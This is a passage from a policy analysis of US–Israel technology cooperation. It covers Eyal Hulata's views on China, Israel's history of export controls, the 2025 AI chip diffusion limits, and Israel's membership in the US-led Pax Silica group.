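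The day before Hulata spoke, President Trump had announced a 17% tariff on Israeli goods, seven points above the basic rate, although Israel had just abolished its last duties on American goods. Hulata said he did not understand how the administration had arrived at the number and hoped the tariff was temporary. It had nothing to do with Chinese investment. Israel can therefore do what Washington asks about China and still lose some of the economic benefit, which weakens the premise that keeping away from China will preserve the collaboration.

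Hulata expects "dramatic positive implications" for the Middle East if the collaboration lasts, and he called a regional collaboration "a beautiful dream to fulfill". The Gulf states want to move from fossil fuels to high-tech economies, and he sees them as places to test, finance and use new technologies.

More partners also mean more ways for technology to leak. Nave Shachar of Startup Nation Central, who gave the keynote at the same event, warned that technology could spill over to the East. Bowman later argued, in FDD's *Beyond the U.S.-Israel MOU* (2025), that Washington should not sell F-35 fighters to Saudi Arabia until it had resolved concerns about Saudi military cooperation with China. A Gulf partner with ties to China could undo what Israel had done to protect its technology at home, and Hulata did not say how he would prevent that.

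Orion doesn't deny that close ties with China would be a problem for the alliance, but he argues that Israel no longer had such ties by 2022. Chinese investment was past its peak, and the share of Israelis with a positive opinion of China had fallen from 66% in 2019 to 48%. Bidders with Chinese partners had lost tenders for light rail and a power plant, and US Navy ships had called at Haifa three times since the Chinese-run terminal opened. He said Israel had chosen the United States as its ally long ago and China was only an economic partner, so Israel did not now have to choose between them.

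Elliott Abrams, a former American official, replied in the same debate that Israel had moved because of American pressure. He asked what Israel would be doing if Washington had said that Israel's dealings with China were its own business. The two accounts can be reconciled, since founders who avoid Chinese money for the sake of American customers choose freely, but do so because the United States objects. In that case, Israel would keep its distance from China for about as long as the United States objected.

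Eiran writes that Israel and China have generally found new grounds for cooperation whenever the United States blocked the old ones. The power-plant contracts of 2025 and the bids for the Tel Aviv metro fit this pattern better than the one Orion describes. Orion's pattern fits technology companies better, since Chinese investment in them has stayed well below its peak.

### Partnership or control?

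Some observers thought the Dialogue was mainly meant to restrain Israel. Ilai Saltzman (2022), in *Israel remains caught between China and the United States*, argued a week after the first meeting that, despite the language of partnership, the Dialogue was meant to keep Israel from selling China technology that Washington considered a threat. An analyst quoted in JNS's *Experts call on Israel to adopt more proactive role in US-China conflict* described it as part of an American campaign to persuade allies to limit or remove Chinese involvement in their infrastructure and digital systems. Orion, who favoured the Dialogue, also said it "was about China".

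Saltzman is probably right about why the Americans wanted it, but he goes too far in treating that as the whole purpose. The US delegation included the departments of agriculture, energy and health, which Washington would hardly have needed to discuss sales to China, and most of the commitments were in their fields. The agreed work on quantum computing also offered Israel something it lacked.

Saltzman's view weakens Hulata's conclusion less than it first appears to. If the United States created the Dialogue largely to keep technology from China, then close ties with China would endanger the alliance, as Hulata assumes without saying so. Saltzman also concludes that Israel's future is with the United States, whatever it might gain in the short term from Chinese business. But if he is right about the Dialogue, the two governments wanted different things from it.

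### How safe is it to rely on one ally?

"We cannot hedge. We'll never hedge," Hulata said at FDD, where he called the United States the only strategic partner Israel has had. Six months earlier, at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, he had said that Israel was "increasingly becoming a partisan issue in Washington" and that this was bad for its long-term security, according to Jewish Insider's *Former Israeli National Security Advisor Eyal Hulata warns about partisan divide*. He was talking about Iran, and warned against a major strike without American coordination.

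The two statements are in tension. If Israel has one ally, and that ally's support increasingly depends on which party is in power, then Israel has no way to offset the risk posed by an American election. Hulata's answer is for Israel to coordinate with whichever administration is in office and avoid treating the alliance as a transaction. This makes a rupture less likely but would not reduce the harm if one occurred.

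Partisanship is not the only danger, since the tariff came from a Republican president whom Netanyahu's government had tried to please. In July 2026 Hulata told an Israeli radio station that the administration's open lack of trust in Israel's government, especially the prime minister, was very troubling, according to the news site Walla. Abrams (2026) argued in *The Iran Deal Comes at a Cost to Israel* that the White House had not acknowledged how its memorandum with Iran harmed Israel.

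China arms Israel's neighbours and has close ties with Iran, so it could not replace the United States even if Israel wanted it to. But Israel could hedge with other partners. It already does more joint research with Europe than with America, and Sherrington Hoffman told the FDD audience that investment and collaboration from Europe and Asia were growing. Hulata is right that Israel has no other source for the weapons and diplomatic backing it gets from the United States, but that doesn't mean its laboratories and companies should also depend on one country.

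The question is becoming more pressing because technology may soon make up more of the alliance. The memorandum giving Israel $3.8 billion a year in American aid expires in September 2028. Netanyahu wants to phase out military aid and concentrate on joint cyber and defence projects, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Shifting Ground*. Bowman's 2025 proposal for FDD would instead raise the American contribution to about $5 billion a year and have Israel put at least $150 million a year into joint military research, with AI as a possible field for further agreements. Hulata is not known to have endorsed Bowman's proposal.

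### Hulata and the call to pivot away from Beijing

FDD published a much harder line on China while Hulata was still in office. In *Time for Israel to pivot away from Beijing*, Nagel and Dubowitz (2022) called on Israel to decouple from China and seek warmer relations with Taiwan. Jacob Nagel had held Hulata's job, as acting head of the NSC under Netanyahu, and Mark Dubowitz runs FDD. They argued that Israel's technology cooperation with China weakens American leadership, on which Israel's security depends, and that China does not clearly separate civilian from military projects. They also stated a premise that Hulata leaves unsaid, that Israeli professors who work with Chinese partners will damage their ability to work with Americans.

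Hulata shares their loyalty to the United States, but he is not known to have called for decoupling, closer ties with Taiwan or an end to joint research with China. He is also not known to have described China, as they do, as an enemy's patron or anything similar.

Hulata, Nagel and Dubowitz were closer on method than their tone suggests. Nagel and Dubowitz did not want new laws for the private sector or declarations that would infuriate Beijing. They trusted a small network of senior officials to limit Chinese ties quietly. Hulata also sees no need to regulate start-ups, though he relies on founders to avoid Chinese money. For infrastructure, he took credit for stronger formal rules.

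Hulata differs most from Nagel and Dubowitz over what the small amount of Chinese investment means. He takes it as a sign that the technology sector has little to fix. Nagel and Dubowitz thought that China's investments were small but strategic, aimed at Israeli strengths such as AI, robotics and autonomous vehicles. Hulata's 90% figure does not address whether the investments are strategic.

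## Export controls and what membership of a US-led bloc gives Israel

Export controls forbid the transfer of listed goods and know-how to foreign buyers, or require a licence for it. Israel tightened its controls on exports to China under American pressure in the mid-2000s, more than a decade before it set up an advisory committee to screen foreign investment in its companies. If Hulata is right that Israel gains by staying close to the United States, that long record of compliance should have helped it get American technology. But in January 2025 the Biden administration left Israel off the list of allies that could buy advanced AI chips freely.

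Hulata is not known to have commented on the chip rules, the Gulf states' chip deals or Pax Silica, so these events can be used to test his argument but not as evidence of what he thinks of them.

### Two routes to the same know-how

Suppose a Chinese drone maker wants the software that an Israeli start-up's cameras use to recognise objects. It could try to buy a copy of the source code, but if the software is on Israel's dual-use list, the start-up would need an export licence, which officials could refuse. Or the drone maker could buy 30% of the start-up, take a seat on the board and learn from the engineers how the software works. The advisory committee could not review that purchase. The start-up would still need a licence to send listed code to China, but officials would struggle to find out what a director had learned at meetings in Tel Aviv.

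Chinese companies have used both routes and others. In *Between Beijing and Washington* (2013), a study of Israeli technology transfers to China, Yoram Evron reports that Israeli exporters often revealed basic components of their products, including source code, to secure a Chinese deal. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, set up a development centre in Israel through a local company, Toga Networks. It offered high salaries to experienced engineers and tried to recruit from the Israeli offices of competitors such as Cisco. Hiring an engineer involves no shipment or share purchase, so it can fall outside both kinds of control.

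### How Washington ended Israeli arms sales to China

Israel and China made more than sixty defence deals between 1979 and 2000, worth $1–2 billion on conservative estimates. In 1996 Israel agreed to supply China with the Phalcon early-warning system. In 1999 the United States publicly demanded that Israel cancel the deal, arguing that the Phalcon would tip the military balance in the Taiwan Strait towards China and could raise American casualties in a war there.

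Israel answered that it had told the Americans about the deal in advance and that the system contained no protected American technology, a claim Washington never disputed. But Israel depended on American military aid, which Washington implicitly threatened to cut, and it wanted American support in its talks with the Palestinians. It cancelled the deal in July 2000, three months after Prime Minister Ehud Barak had hinted to President Jiang Zemin that it would go ahead.

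The 2005 dispute concerned Harpy attack drones that China had bought in the 1990s and sent back to Israel for work. Israel called the work maintenance, while the Americans called it an upgrade and accused Israeli officials of deceiving them. According to Evron, Washington demanded that Israel keep the drones, suspend all defence technology ties with China and report in detail on past transfers. It also wanted a memorandum requiring American approval for defence and dual-use exports to China, and the removal of senior Defence Ministry officials, including the director general.

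China did not retaliate economically, and trade continued to grow. But Israel lost some influence over its own security. In the 1980s it had persuaded China to stop transferring ballistic missiles to Arab countries, and had stopped selling arms to Taiwan in return. Evron thinks the end of defence ties left Israel with no substantial way to influence China's actions in the Middle East.

### How closely Israeli law follows American lists

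Until 2006, one Defence Ministry unit both promoted and licensed arms exports. Israel then moved licensing to a separate directorate, and a 2007 law brought the foreign and industry ministries into the process. The law also incorporated the dual-use list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among arms-exporting states, although Israel was not a member. A company must check for itself whether its product, part or know-how is on the list, and apply for a licence if it is.

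Formally, Israel follows an international list rather than an American one, but for China it went further. If officials suspect that an item falls under the understandings reached with Washington after the Harpy affair, they send the application to the Defence Ministry, and some items also need American approval. Evron reports that deals fell through because Washington took too long. He also says Israel's list of technologies barred to China is longer than the American one. For example, Israeli companies could not sell security equipment for the 2008 Beijing Olympics, while other Western companies did.

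Evron wrote in 2013, before the United States began restricting AI chips, so his account doesn't show whether Israel has since copied those limits. That may not matter much for American-designed chips, because the controls the United States introduced in October 2022 cover re-exports to China as well as direct sales. An Israeli company would need an American licence to resell controlled chips there, whatever Israeli law required.

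### The chip limits of January 2025

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set out the AI Diffusion Rule in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which applied American export controls to almost the whole world. Eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, Taiwan and Ireland, were largely exempt. Israel was not among them and faced American chip limits for the first time, as Ariel Sobelman and Michael Genkin pointed out in an INSS paper published the same month.

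The rule limited total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's computing power, because a limit on the number of chips would have counted old and new models equally. The chip equivalents below come from the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and refer to the advanced chips of the time.

| Route for a buyer in a country such as Israel | Limit in TPP | Roughly, in chips |
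|---|---|---|
| Small orders, outside the country cap | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, under the country cap | 790 million per country for 2025–27 in total | 50,000 |
| The same, if the government gives security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Data-centre company with approved "national" status, outside the cap | 5.06 billion per company in each country by 2027 | 320,000 |

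Israel could therefore import more than the cap of 50,000 chips. A company that passed a demanding security review could buy far more, and large American cloud companies had a separate route. The cap also would not have stopped the national supercomputer that Bennett's government had initiated in 2021. Sobelman and Genkin estimated that its budget would pay for about 1,500 chips, few enough to qualify as a small order, and they worried less about the cap than about the state's failure to build the supercomputer.

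Even so, the rule gives some reason to doubt that alignment secures access. A government could double its cap by aligning its export controls and technology security with Washington's, but that alone did not exempt it. The Bureau chose the exempt countries because they had safeguards against diversion and companies likely to use AI in ways that served shared interests. Those criteria don't establish that Israel was left out because of its dealings with China, and Switzerland was left out too.

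In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), it complained that the rule reduced dozens of countries to "second-tier status". But it had not formally repealed the rule by mid-2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026).

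In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, decided that the announcement itself counted as a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. Another law firm, Pillsbury (2026), concluded that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. Exporters can ignore the Diffusion Rule for now, but Israel's relief depends on a decision not to enforce it. A later administration could reverse that decision more easily than a repeal.

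### Chips for the Gulf, and for China

The Gulf states gained more visibly from the change than Israel did. The United Arab Emirates and Qatar would have faced the same country cap as Israel. By June 2026 Washington was working with the Emirates on what it called an AI Acceleration Partnership, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). In July The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* cited a report that Emirati AI companies could buy chips freely, as a reward for the country's help in the Iran war.

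On 23 November the United States announced its approval of 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar, up to 200,000 of them for American-owned data centres there. A week later the chip designer Nvidia said its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030. Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) reports the two together, although the Israeli figure is a company's forecast of what its customers will install, not a government's permission to buy. Israel probably doesn't need a comparable approval, since the American limits that preceded the Diffusion Rule did not cover it.

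Israel therefore seems likely to get a large supply, several times what the country cap would have allowed under ordinary licences. But the Gulf deals make it hard to attribute this to decades of alignment, since the Emirates apparently earned wider access by helping in one war. Hulata wants Israel to avoid treating the alliance as a transaction, and he would have to explain why Washington should avoid it too.

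China has regained some access. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips below a set performance level. By November the United States had approved about 880,000 AI chips for China, according to congressional records in International Business Times' *US Approved 880,000 AI Chips For China. Pentagon-Linked Firms On List* (2026), though they may not all have been delivered. Israel still has better access than China, and Nvidia's plan for Israel involves its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. But the United States is now selling chips to China while expecting Israel to keep its distance from China.

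### Pax Silica and the agreements of 2026

Pax Silica is a US-led group of states that cooperate on AI, chips and their supply chains. Israel was one of seven countries that signed its declaration at the launch in December 2025. Jewish Insider reported in *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) that the Emirates and Qatar joined in January 2026. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by ITIF, a Washington technology think tank.

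*Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains the full declaration. Its signatories "will endeavor" to give "trusted partners" access to the technologies behind AI. They also intend to strengthen investment security and see a need to cooperate in protecting sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". The text does not name China, set a quantity of chips or penalize governments that do nothing.

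Members get some practical help. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes a "concierge" service for governments buying American AI products. But foreign companies appear unable to join the consortia that will export complete American AI systems, which makes the arrangement less attractive to a country like Israel that wants to sell technology as well as buy it.

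On 16 January 2026 Israel and the United States signed a separate statement in Jerusalem, the *Joint Statement of the United States and Israel* (2026). It covers research security and joint work on AI, chips, robotics, space and energy, and describes Israel as a future "Pax Silica node". It states that it creates no legally binding obligations and commits neither side to spend money. At the ceremony Erez Askal, the head of Israel's AI directorate, promised joint laboratories in Israel, according to JNS's *US, Israel launch strategic partnership on AI in Jerusalem* (2026). The laboratories will need separate funding. Like the Technology Dialogue of 2022, the statement sets out intentions and leaves each government to decide how far to act on them.

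Israel's own programme has more force, at least at home. The cabinet approved a national AI programme on 16 June 2026, and Askal presented his priorities in Washington during that month's Pax Silica summit. They include using AI to defend networks, protecting AI models from attack, and detecting deepfakes. In FDD's *Israel’s New AI Directorate Is an Opening for the U.S* (2026), Leah Siskind urged Congress to adopt two pending amendments, one on joint AI and quantum research, the other on a US–Israel AI centre in America. She also wanted an AI track in the BIRD programme, which Hulata had proposed expanding tenfold.

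| Measure | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's 2007 export control law | Binds Israeli exporters | In force |
| AI Diffusion Rule | A binding US regulation on paper | Unenforced since May 2025; not formally repealed by mid-2026 |
| Pax Silica Declaration | Political declaration | 25 signatories by August 2026 |
| US–Israel AI statement | Expressly not binding | Signed in January 2026 |
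| Israel's AI programme | Cabinet decision, with no force in the United States | Approved in June 2026; a new cabinet could change it |

On 16 November 2026, Israel also joined Pax Silica's founding members in signing the San Francisco Declaration. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026) gives the declaration's aims as securing AI infrastructure and protecting sensitive technology. They resemble the earlier declaration's aims and don't by themselves create a legal duty or a promise of chips.

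### Useful to Washington, or dependent on it?

Hadas Lorber, a former head of the NSC's foreign policy division, makes the best case for membership. She told a conference in May 2026 that the values Israel and America share were fraying, but that Israeli technology helps America in its rivalry with China. She said Pax Silica marks a shift "away from dependency and toward an Israeli contribution", according to JNS's *AI can cement the US-Israel alliance long-term, experts say*. Yochai Guiski had made a similar argument in INSS's *American Strategy and Policy toward China* (2025), urging Israel to remain relevant and valuable to Washington on the issue Washington cares about most.

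This argument is stronger than an appeal to loyalty because it fits how the Emirates got their chips. It also offers an answer to Hulata's worry about partisanship, since an administration that disliked Israel's government might still want the country's cybersecurity expertise. But Israel is now one of at least 25 members, and its usefulness may get its requests heard but not prioritised when chips are scarce.

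The opposing view is that Israel has given up freedom of action for a supply that nobody guarantees. Its restrictions on exports to China are enforceable, but the United States has promised only to try to provide access. Evron argued that the restrictions had put Israeli companies at a competitive disadvantage and deprived Israel of a political tool in its relations with China. But Israel accepted most of these disadvantages in 2005 to protect its military aid, and leaving Pax Silica would hardly reverse them. The declaration itself adds few obligations for Israel.

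Sobelman and Genkin see the danger in dependence on foreign computing, which they compare to dependence on foreign energy, water or food. They want the government to set a target for national computing capacity, as it does for electricity, though they doubt that Israel could train the most advanced models alone. Data centres on Israeli soil would give some protection, because chips already installed would keep working if Washington stopped selling new ones. That protection would not last long, because the computing power AI requires grows fourfold each year while hardware becomes only about 1.4 times as efficient, according to estimates Sobelman and Genkin cite.
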